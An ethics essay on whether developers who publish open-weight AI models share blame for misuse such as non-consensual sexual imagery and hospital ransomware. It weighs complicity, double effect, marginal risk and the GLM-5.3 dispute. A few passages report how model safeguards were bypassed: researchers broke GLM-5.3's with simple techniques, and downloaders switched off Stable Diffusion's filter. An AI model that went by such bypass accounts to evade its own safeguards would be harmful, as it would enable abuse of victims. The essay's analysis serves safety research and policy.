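The host ranks as the least essential because people can usually get the files elsewhere. It would rank higher if nearly all the files passed through one site, as they did in the 4chan study. Its managers may not care whether any woman is humiliated, but its income depends on customers getting what they came for. The managers might say that they run a neutral library. Pauer-Studer suggests testing such claims by asking whether people's descriptions of their work are coherent given the rules and aims of their organisation, rather than whether they sincerely believe those descriptions. The library description would fail this test for a site that sorts its models by the names of the women they depict and charges for downloads.

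The ranks can't be added up because nobody knows how much weight to give being essential relative to being close. But on most reasonable weightings, the host is more to blame than either releaser, and the releaser with safeguards is the least to blame. Lepora and Goodin would still call that releaser slightly complicit if it knew that some users would get round its safeguards. Kutz's principle would not apply to either releaser, even the one that took no precautions, which is a good reason to think that complicity shouldn't require joining in.

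## The view that release can be right even though it enables wrongs

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a careful releaser can be slightly complicit in misuse and still have made the right choice. Defenders of open weights seldom talk about complicity, but many hold a similar view. They expect some people to do harm with open models but think it is right to publish them anyway, because the models do so much good.

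### What advocates say openness is good for

The most prominent recent statement of the case is the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* of July 2026. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 companies and other organisations had signed it by early August. Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the letter was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

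The signers say that open weights let small firms, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They expect competition to stop the gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands", and they want customers to be able to keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also claim that openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can look for faults in an open model and defenders of computer systems need models as good as the attackers'.

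Other advocates put more weight on freedom. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says that users can truly own an open model but can use a closed one only on the company's terms. If AI becomes essential to everyday life, he thinks this could be the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) similarly warns of an economy in which small businesses and public agencies "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

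Release also helps researchers. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that people who have the weights can run stronger attacks on a model in safety tests and study its inner workings more thoroughly. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check developers' claims about their own models.

Dario Amodei replied to the letter three days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never called for a ban, and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He agreed with the signers about access, competition and customers' control. But he denied that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted to require developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release.

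Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the think tank Demos, pointed out in an interview with the Carnegie Council that someone who wants to misuse a model mostly needs just the weights, while researchers often need the training code and other information as well. A company that publishes only the weights may therefore create most of the danger and only some of the benefits of openness. This is a fair criticism of the claims about research, but it hardly affects those about ownership and privacy, since people can run a model on their own computers without knowing how it was trained.

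Most of these arguments are about whether governments should restrict open weights, but someone can oppose a ban and still think a particular company was wrong to publish a particular model. Alexander expects criminals to use open models for hacking, and he expects a ban after the first serious disaster. He advises people who worry about AI not to use political capital fighting open weights before then, and to save it for causes where there is no alternative. He admits that accepting the damage in the meantime sounds callous. His advice may suit campaigners, but a developer doesn't need political capital to keep its own weights private, so one that releases them needs a separate argument that the release itself was right.

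### Weighing expected benefits and harms

The simplest argument is that the release could be expected to do more good than harm. Douglas applies this reasoning to scientific research that people can misuse in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*. Suppose a scientist is considering a project on how a flu virus could become airborne. The results have a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. The expected gain is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives, so the scientist should not go ahead.

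The answer reverses if the chance of an attack is below 2.5%, and nobody could estimate that chance so precisely. Douglas accepts that there may be no good evidence for the probabilities, and that people misjudge outcomes that affect them personally. He therefore treats the result as an imperfect guide. He also suggests that a committee of experts could do the work with less effort than individual scientists. For open weights, a committee would also have the advantage of not owning the model.

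*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the claim that openness helps defenders. Keeping a model private delays only people who cannot get something equally good elsewhere. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software probably can't. If people find substitutes at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that someone still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The paper's baseline rates, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, are assumed, not measured. At these rates, an attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender a 50% chance.

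A release gives something new only to those who would otherwise still lack it, so on these figures it helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. It helps opportunists most, because a bored teenager or petty extortionist has almost no chance of getting a substitute for a private model. In the image case, most of the wrongdoers are opportunists, and defenders could do little with the model.

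Commey finds that each of four policies, ranging from controlled access to publication with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions, and so does not conclude that release is better. This supports Amodei more than the signers, because whether a release favours defenders depends on the particular model and on who could have got something similar.

Even with perfect figures, some people would object to an expected-value calculation because it leaves out how the releaser is connected to the harm and, unless adjusted, who suffers. Douglas suggests using expected value as the default and asking anyone who departs from it to give a reason. Two other moral arguments offer such reasons.

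### Harm as a side effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Uniacke, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, imagines that her brakes fail on a hill. She swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, knowing she will hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Her plan would work just as well if he escaped.

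The traditional doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be acceptable in itself, the person must not intend the harm, the good must not come about by means of the harm, and the good must be important enough to compensate for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* adds that people should look for less harmful alternatives. It cites Michael Walzer's argument that they must also accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm.

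Releasing a model differs from typical cases of double effect because the harm is less certain and depends on someone else's choice. But Uniacke thinks the doctrine can apply to harm that another person causes. Her example is someone who takes a job as a bartender, knowing that sooner or later a customer will drive home drunk and may kill someone. The bartender has to take this into account and can be asked to answer for it. She also holds that people who supply the means for a wrong have a stronger duty than bystanders to prevent it.

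The image company's and the coding company's plans would both have succeeded if nobody had misused their models. But suppose another company leaves its model good at generating nudes because it expects abusive users to push up the download figures it shows to investors. That company is relying on misuse, even if it finds the abuse distasteful.

Double effect does not justify the image company's release either, but for a different reason. The company could have made its model bad at producing nudes while keeping it useful for other purposes, so it did not need to enable this harm to do good. However useful the model is, that does not justify releasing it without this change.

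The coding company had alternatives too, though its users would have lost more under them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose letting only verified researchers download the riskiest models, as some medical databases do with their data, or letting people work with a model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Either would have preserved some of the benefit to hospitals, but ordinary programmers would not have had a model of their own, and the volunteer maintainer might not have qualified for access.

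Whether these count as less harmful ways of doing the same good depends on what good the company was trying to do. Verified access might have achieved most of it if the aim was to make hospital software safer, but only publication would make programmers independent of AI companies. The company can't get around the condition just by claiming the second aim, because it would then have to argue that this independence is worth the attacks that publication makes possible.

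Another possibility was to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Commey points out that such a head start works only if the defenders have their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ and the company publishes after τ years, then on Commey's assumptions the chance of success is:

[μ ÷ (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

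Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2 (an invented figure), and take Commey's rate of 0.95 for attackers. If the company waits six months before publishing, the chance of success is about 52%. If it waits a year, the chance is about 64%. However long the company waits, the chance can't exceed 68%, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. A short delay could therefore achieve most of what a long one could, which makes it hard to justify publishing a strong hacking model with no delay.

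### Release as the lesser evil

A releaser might also argue that withholding the model would have been worse. In the standard example of a lesser evil, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one worker. Most people think she may turn it. The worker has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, so she infringes that right by turning the trolley, but she is justified in doing so.

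The justification works because she prevents a greater harm. She could not justifiably send the trolley towards the worker so that five people would get to the theatre on time. An image company whose model mainly makes illustration cheaper is in much the same position, because this is a benefit but does not prevent serious harm. The coding company has a better case, since gangs attack hospitals through flaws that programmers could have repaired, but it would need good evidence that its model prevents considerably more harm than it enables.

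A company that defends its release as the lesser evil would also need to show that no safer kind of release would have prevented as much harm. *Compensation and Necessity in War* (Bazargan-Forward, 2026) explains that force is unjustified if a less harmful means is available, even if it meets every other requirement. The same should apply to releasing a model.

This makes the argument very hard to apply to the most dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. Amodei's statement gives a reason to doubt that help for defenders would make up for the danger. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years.

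Many philosophers think the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to, and the doctrine of double effect also permits acts without requiring them. If release is likewise only permitted, a developer that keeps its weights private does no wrong, even when publishing them would have been justified.

### Victims who never agreed to the risk

The woman in the image case may have gained nothing from the model, and nobody asked whether she would accept the risk. Suppose a million users each save ten minutes by using it to make birthday cards, which adds up to about 19 years. She can reply that each of them gained only ten minutes, and none of them could reasonably tell her that this matters more than what happened to her. If one should compare people's complaints individually instead of adding up the small ones, no number of birthday cards could justify what she suffered.

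This objection may also rule out many things that people accept. Cars, for example, kill pedestrians every year, and much of the benefit to society is convenience. The usual reply is to consider the risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. If each person can expect to gain more from cars than she risks, then everyone has a reason to accept them, including the eventual victims.

The reply suits the hacking case fairly well. Almost anyone might need a hospital, so almost anyone benefits when programmers repair hospital software. If the model prevents more attacks than it enables, its release may have lowered the risk even for the patients whose ambulances were later diverted. The reply works badly in the image case. *Video Deepfake Abuse* denies that this kind of abuse shows open weights to be harmful overall, but notes that women and girls suffer a disproportionate share of it. A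 schoolgirl who has no use for an image generator can expect to be worse off because of the release. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about cars, since drivers may have accepted a risk that pedestrians on the pavement have not.

The risk from cars is also acceptable partly because manufacturers recall faulty ones, courts disqualify bad drivers and insurers pay victims. Most of these arrangements have no equivalent for open weights.

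Encryption is a closer comparison. Nobody can withdraw an encryption method after publishing it, and criminals use encryption to hide what they do. Yet it protects everyone who banks online, and there is no known way to make it fail only for criminals. The coding company can make a similar claim about its model if attack and defence require the same skills. Its case is still somewhat weaker, because encryption mainly helps criminals conceal crimes, whereas a hacking model may enable them to commit crimes they couldn't commit before. The image company can't make this claim, because a safer version of its model was possible.

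*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that fire is a better comparison, since people shared it while writing fire codes and building fire trucks. Alexander also relies on society to react in time. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as deadly before making it a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should serve as a warning. But learning from accidents is reasonable only if they are survivable, and Alexander concedes that the warning might not come, because such attacks are rare and AI is advancing fast. A ban imposed after the first disaster would also leave criminals with the copies they had already downloaded.

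AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. In August 2025 it judged that the best models gave bad actors a negligible advantage. A year later, Alexander thought AI might already be superhuman at hacking. Demanding strong evidence makes sense for a legislature, which would otherwise be restricting everyone on a guess. It is a poor rule for a releaser, who can test a model before publishing it and can't undo the release if later tests turn out badly. AI Frontiers comes close to accepting this, since it would require outside evaluations before release if necessary.

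### Justification, excuse and what a releaser may still owe

A person with a justification has done nothing wrong, while a person with an excuse has done wrong but deserves less blame for it, or none. The coding company offers a justification when it argues that its model was worth releasing despite the attacks. The image company would offer an excuse if it said that a reputable laboratory had tested its model and mistakenly reported that it could not produce nudes.

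Whether a release was justified or merely excusable depends partly on what makes an act right. Douglas notes that some consequentialists judge acts by their actual results and others by the results a person could foresee. A careful release that unexpectedly leads to disaster was wrong but excusable if actual results are the standard, and right if foreseeable results are. The difference matters most when the company plans its next model. A company whose release was justified may do the same again in similar circumstances, but one that was excused because a faulty test misled it should not repeat the release after learning of the mistake.

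Someone who acts justifiably can still owe something to the victim. Uniacke was right to swerve, but she could hardly treat injuring the pedestrian like hitting a lamp post. Eggert (2024) argues in *Compensating beneficiaries* that people harmed as a side effect of a justified military rescue can have a claim to compensation, even if the rescue saved their lives. Likewise, the hospital might have a claim after the ransom attack, even if the coding company's model had earlier helped repair worse flaws in its network.

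Eggert adds that the people who caused a justified harm are not necessarily the ones who should pay for it. This seems right for open weights. If the release was justified because thousands of businesses benefit from a free model, it would be odd to make the company that released it pay for all the harm while the businesses that profit from the model pay nothing.

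## Does it matter that someone else would have released a similar model?

A releaser whose model does too little good to justify its harms may still have a defence. If the coding company had kept its model private, the ransom gang could have waited a few weeks for a rival to publish one as good, and the hospital would still have had to turn ambulances away. The company can argue that it should not take the blame for an attack that would have happened without its release.

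The defence that someone else would have released a similar model resembles one that arms dealers use. It combines a factual claim, that another model would have served the wrongdoer as well, with a moral claim, that this frees the releaser from blame.

### Glover's bandits and Williams's chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the claim that an act that changes nothing cannot be very wrong. Glover cared a great deal about consequences, so he took this claim seriously. But he believed that people appeal to it too easily, because they forget indirect effects, such as one person's refusal encouraging others, and treat very small harms as no harm at all.

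Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who find a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits later have scruples, so on their next raid each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can feel the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have hurt no one, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the total rather than as zero.

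In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams objected to this whole way of thinking. He imagines George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the work will go ahead anyway, and that the next man in line has no scruples and will probably pursue it with more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this was wrong, because it treats George's convictions as one more item to be outweighed, when he has built his life around them. He held that each person is specially responsible for what they themselves do.

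George's case supports a developer that wants to keep its weights private, since it suggests that refusing is not foolish just because a rival will publish. It gives weaker grounds for condemning a developer that publishes. The coding company believes in open models, so publishing does not go against its convictions, and Williams did not argue that anyone who took the job would be doing wrong.

### The second assassin

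Kaiserman's assassin cases deal more directly with blame for a result. In One Assassin, A shoots and kills V. In Two Assassins, A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In Hardy Victim, A and B again shoot together, but V is tougher than they realise, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

In Two Assassins, A can truthfully say that V would have died anyway. Kaiserman still holds A just as responsible as in One Assassin, because A's bullet was enough to cause the death. (He uses this case to show that responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among wrongdoers.) In Hardy Victim, V would have survived a single bullet, so A's shot did make a difference. Yet he thinks A is less responsible in this case, because A's shot only contributed to the death. So someone can be fully responsible for a death without having made a difference to whether it occurred,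 and making a difference does not guarantee full responsibility.

Zimmerman disagrees about Hardy Victim. He argues that every shot depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and that B's shot is just another of these conditions. But he and Kaiserman agree about Two Assassins.

A rival that has not released its model is like an assassin who waits on a roof and never fires. If assassin B's bullet does not reduce assassin A's responsibility for a killing, B's merely being ready to shoot can hardly reduce it. So the coding company keeps whatever responsibility it had for the hospital attack, even if a rival was about to publish a similar model.

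The rival may still affect what the company owes, because on Barry's view victims have a weaker complaint when other people would have harmed them anyway. A company whose release made no difference might therefore owe less compensation, even though it is just as responsible.

### Waste in the lake

The assassins case shows how to judge an act after someone has died, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know whether it has a reason to hold back. *Responding to Global Poverty* (Barry and Øverland, 2016) discusses this question using a case that *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) retells. Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the water, the lake rises and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even if Tom had stayed at home.

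Barry and Øverland say that Tom "overdetermines" the harm, meaning that his act makes no apparent difference but is the kind of act that does harm when many people do it. They think he has a reason to stop because his load might be among those that actually flood the island. If people tip their loads in one after another, only the first forty drown Robinson, but if they all tip at once, each load plays some part. Tom's reason is stronger the more likely he is to be part of the actual cause and the worse the outcome, but the burden that stopping would place on him or others can outweigh it.

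*Individual contributions to collective harm* objects that this reason may be too weak. One driver's emissions, for instance, contribute at most a tiny amount to any drought, so the pleasure of a drive could outweigh the reason not to take it. The account also gives people no reason to hold back if they know that the harm is already complete. These are good objections in the case of climate change, but they are weaker in the case of releasers. A gang may need only one capable model, so the model it uses contributes far more to the attack than one car does to a drought. And the developer of a very popular model can be nearly certain that some criminals will choose it.

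### How much worse, and which harms

Suppose a model's hacking ability leads to 100 extra crimes a year, spread evenly, and a rival would have published an equally capable open model three months later. The release then adds only the crimes committed in those three months, or about 25.

Now suppose that 40% of the criminals stay with the first company's model when the rival's appears. They use it in 30 of the 75 crimes in the remaining nine months. Criminals therefore use it in 55 crimes over the year, although releasing it added only 25.

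A government deciding whether to restrict the model should care mainly about the 25 crimes that would not have happened without it. But a victim of any of the 55 crimes can ask the company to answer for its part. If the assassin cases are a good guide, the company cannot deny responsibility for the other 30 by saying that the criminals would have found something else.

The figure of 25 is also correct only if the rival is certain to release its model. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody publishes an equal model within the year, the expected addition is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100, or 40 crimes.

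Releases can also speed up rivals. Other developers can study the published weights, train their own models on the first model's answers, and feel pressure to match it. Suppose a rival would have needed six months to publish a similar model, but the first release helps it publish in three. The first release has then added 50 crimes, not 25. A releaser cannot subtract harm because a competitor soon followed if its own release sped that competitor up.

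The effect of a delay also depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If programmers will finish repairing the relevant flaws by the end of the year whether or not a model is released, a three-month delay prevents 25 crimes. If they start only when a dangerous open model appears, and then take a year, 100 crimes will happen either way, and the release only makes them happen sooner.

### Marginal risk

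In policy debates, the defence usually appeals to marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or an older open model, the marginal risk of a new model is small, even if its answers look alarming.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert thinks a government should ask two questions before blocking a release. The first is whether the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. The second is whether blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than merely send people to another country or distributor. He would allow a block only on clear evidence that the answer to both is yes.

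This is a sensible test for governments. A ban that only changes where people download their models burdens the public without protecting anyone. But the second question is a bad one for releasers to ask about themselves. If five companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that holding back alone would achieve nothing. All five then publish, although together they could have prevented the harm. Governments face a similar problem, but they can make agreements more easily than competing companies can.

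The first question depends on what counts as available. A closed model is a fair comparison only if wrongdoers can get it to do the same things. Comparing each model only with the one before can also hide a large total increase in harm. If each new open model raises the number of some kind of crime by 10%, no single release looks very important, but after ten releases there are about 2.6 times as many crimes. The releasers are then in much the same position as Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every plate.

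The image company has good factual grounds for arguing that its model adds little marginal risk. People who make sexual images already have SDXL and Flux, so one more unfiltered model may add few pictures. But this hardly excuses the company morally, because it could have prevented even those few with little effort.

### How far away is the next open model?

Most published estimates measure how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first matched the leading open models' scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

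Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's running list of its findings, put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general ability in May. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier reported a hacking lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

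These figures show how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model gains some ability, which is different from the three months in the worked example. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, counts on about six months of such warning. But a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards gains little from its existence, so the difference a release makes depends on how soon another *open* model would have matched it.

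Sometimes someone else has already released a similar model. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. Anyone who wanted an open model for general purposes, good or bad, could already get a better one. The comparison is less reliable for hacking, because Moonshot had filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi's training data.

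*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline that can be used to estimate the usual wait for another strong open model. For 2026, it lists GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, so strong open models can arrive only a month apart. But three of those four came from Z.ai, which can hardly defend one release by saying it was about to publish another. The next strong model also may not be as good at hacking. GLM-5.3 was still the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in mid-October, so no other open model had matched it on that measure for at least six weeks.

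### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best recent test of the defence because people disagree about how much difference its release made. The background is that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, only to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software.

The free models already available don't justify releasing a more capable one, because the new model can still add to the hacking ability that is public. Even before GLM-5.3, some people thought that restricting such models had become pointless. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that "the genie is out of the bottle" because free models had caught up so far. This is fair advice to organisations that need to defend themselves, but there were still greater capabilities to release, and Z.ai published a more capable model two months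 later.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they accepted that it also helps defenders. They got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has a commercial interest in concluding that the release was harmful. But the finding about safeguards suggests that closed models were not an easy substitute for the people most likely to misuse GLM-5.3.

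Others have also found the model unusually capable. The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), that was Irregular's best result for any open model, though behind the leading closed ones. Researchers at Epoch AI found that it could turn published security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). These tests show what the model can do, but they don't measure how many crimes its release added.

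Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, had argued the opposite a few weeks earlier. He wrote that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same class of ability and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He expected "an acceleration" rather than a sudden jump in risk.

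A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still thought finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. But he conceded that he should have defined "fine", and doubted it was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the whole industry handles software.

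Lambert was right to reconsider the word "fine", because some hospitals could be harmed even if the world as a whole was fine. His claim that a leak would have been an acceleration is more useful because it can be quantified. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. At the invented rate of 100 crimes a year, a leak in April would have added about 33 crimes before an open model of that class arrived anyway. That harm would still matter, though it is far from a collapse of civilisation.

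We can't infer much about GLM-5.3's contribution from a quiet September or a bad October. September may have seemed quiet because victims often discover break-ins late. Closed models and human researchers also find flaws, and people disclosed many of October's flaws so that others could repair them.

### What evidence would settle it

In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) cite figures from the security firm GreyNoise on a hacking campaign that began at the end of August. One operator used hundreds of AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to break into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. This is good evidence that open models contribute to serious crime, but it doesn't show whether the operator would have managed just as well with a different model.

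To find out whether a release made a difference, investigators would need to record which model and version wrongdoers used, which others they tried first, and why they gave those up. Seized computers and chat logs could sometimes show this. Researchers could also rerun the steps of a known attack with other open models, both those available at the time and those published later. If an older model succeeds with similar effort and expense, the release probably made little difference to that attack. If no other model succeeds until one published five months later, the release made the attack possible about five months sooner, unless it also helped the later developer catch up.

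Counting crimes before and after a release would help only with a suitable comparison, such as between attacks that depend on the new ability and similar attacks that do not. For images, researchers could study what happens when a popular developer makes its next model bad at producing nudes. The defence is probably factually sound if the people who make add-on files stay with the old model or move to a rival's, but not if many of them give up.

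## How much releasers can foresee and prevent

If investigators prove that the ransom gang could not have broken into the hospital without the coding company's model, then the release made a difference. But the company may still deserve little blame if it could not have foreseen such an attack, or could have prevented it only with great sacrifice.

Foresight and the burden of taking precautions matter on every view that leaves the releaser some responsibility. Blomberg, Kaiserman, and Lepora and Goodin consider what a person could foresee. How burdensome it would be to avoid the harm matters in Barry and Øverland's view of enabling and in the doctrine of double effect.

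It makes sense to consider foresight and cost together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the image company expects users to make 10,000 abusive pictures a year, and that filtering its training data would cost $200,000 and prevent 60% of them. The filter would cost about $33 per picture prevented in the first year. If the company saw only a one-in-ten chance of that much abuse, and otherwise expected none, the expected cost would be about $333 per picture, which is still tiny compared with the harm to the woman in the image case. A company can therefore be at fault for ignoring a harm it thought unlikely. The coding company has a harder calculation, because a filter might also make its model less useful.

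When millions of people download a model, some misuse is nearly certain. A releaser can start taking precautions once it knows what kind of misuse to expect, even if it doesn't know who the wrongdoer will be.

### Stable Diffusion and the first wave of abuse

A company that releases the first model of a new kind has much less evidence about how it might be misused than one that releases the tenth. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. This raises the question of what Stability AI could have known in August 2022, when it published the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion.

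*Video Deepfake Abuse*, by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (December 2025, since updated), describes this history. Before 2022, making a convincing fake took skill and time, and most AI pictures looked artificial. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which could make nearly photorealistic pictures from a line of text. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests that named celebrities and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later bypassed some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

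Stable Diffusion came out four months later with open weights. Stability AI had written a licence and a user agreement, run a beta test and added a filter that blocked sexual output. Downloaders could switch the filter off, and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence. It had trained the model on web images that included a lot of pornography, and it reported no tests for sexual images of real people. Within months, users were sharing versions that specialised in such images.

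The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports of child exploitation involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These totals cover several kinds of exploitation and do not separate open models from closed ones, so they do not measure Stability AI's contribution.

Stability AI could have foreseen the general kind of abuse. "Undressing" software had been spreading since 2017, and OpenAI had just taken public precautions against the same danger. Stability AI's filter suggests it expected people to ask for sexual pictures.

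Other problems were harder to predict. Early abusers mostly made pictures of celebrities, but software that other people published over the following months put anyone with a few photographs online at risk. Researchers discovered only in December 2023 that the image collection used to train the model contained illegal images of children. Stability AI therefore has a partial excuse for the scale of the abuse that followed, but a company that made the same choices today would not.

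### What happened when Stability AI filtered its data

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering adult content out of its training images. Users complained that it was bad at depicting nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model-sharing site for sexual pictures made with each generation of the model. They found at least 179,345 results for the first generation, 128 for the filtered one, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, which followed in July 2023. They infer that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images after the complaints, though the company's report on SDXL does not describe that part of the data.

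The filter's effect was smaller than the fall from 179,345 to 128 suggests, because the filtered generation was unpopular for every use. The same site had 186 sexual models adapted from it, compared with 37,075 from the first generation. The study's ratios of sexual to other models imply that the site also had only about 930 other models adapted from the filtered generation, compared with roughly 75,700 from the first. Sexual models therefore made up about 17% of those adapted from the filtered generation, 33% of those from the first and 41% of those from SDXL. Halving the share is still a good result for one precaution, although changes to the model's design may explain some of the drop.

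The episode also bears on blame for later releases. By mid-2023 Stability AI had seen its first model misused and had tried a precaution that seemed to work, so it could no longer say it didn't know what would happen or what to do about it. It could point to the users it lost over the precaution, but some of them left because they could no longer make the pictures the filter was meant to prevent, and losing them hardly counts in its favour.

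A filter also stops some people from making sexual images they were entitled to make because, as Kamachee and colleagues accept, a model needs much the same ability to make such images with consent as without it. This loss matters, but it seems small next to the abuse, especially as adults who want such a model could still train one with the consent of the people in the pictures.

### Ten video models

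Video generators have since reached the quality that image generators reached in 2022. To see whether the pattern was repeating, Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open-weight video models, each from a single developer. They chose general-purpose models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month from Hugging Face, a large hosting site.

They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for ones where they could count search results, and chose six discussion forums (three of them sexual), the model-sharing site and an archive of it. They searched for each family's name and calculated its share of the sexual results and of the other results. A family with 40% of the sexual results but 16% of the others has a ratio of about 2.5, which suggests that people use it disproportionately for sexual content.

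The table covers six of the ten families. The first figure in each cell is the family's share of non-sexual results, and the second is its share of sexual results.

| Model family | Forum posts | Adapted models | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% / 40% | 41% / 62% | 91% / 94% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% / 46% | 9% / 8% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% / 6% | 24% / 16% | 3% / 5% |
| LTX-Video | 11% / 0.5% | 3% / 6% | 6% / 1% |
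| Cosmos | 6% / 0.1% | 4% / 3% | No data |
| Mochi 1 | 4% / 0.2% | 14% / 0.7% | No data |

Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leads on most of these measures. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" if they train realistic video models without effective filtering, add too few safeguards after training and publish the weights.

There is good evidence that releasers foresee misuse, and some of the best is in their licences. Five of the ten developers prohibit sexual images made without consent. Of those five, only the developer of Cosmos reported any technical precaution against such images, which was to test the model for sexual content. None of the ten reported testing how its model behaved after someone fine-tuned it to do harm, although some developers of language models do this. A developer that forbids a misuse in writing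 but takes no other step against it looks more reckless than negligent, because it plainly considered the risk.

However, a developer may have taken measures that its report doesn't mention. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports in English. They wrote to all ten developers, but only the developer of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that it had done some filtering and testing.

The usage figures are weaker evidence. The researchers could not ethically search for images made without consent, so they counted sexual content of all kinds and assumed that the two are correlated. Their counts came from search results, which can include irrelevant posts, and covered only English-language sites.

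Popularity also explains much of Wan's lead. It explains most of the lead in videos, since Wan accounts for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the others. The measures give conflicting results for other families too. LTX-Video appears overrepresented among sexual adapted models but heavily underrepresented among sexual forum posts and videos.

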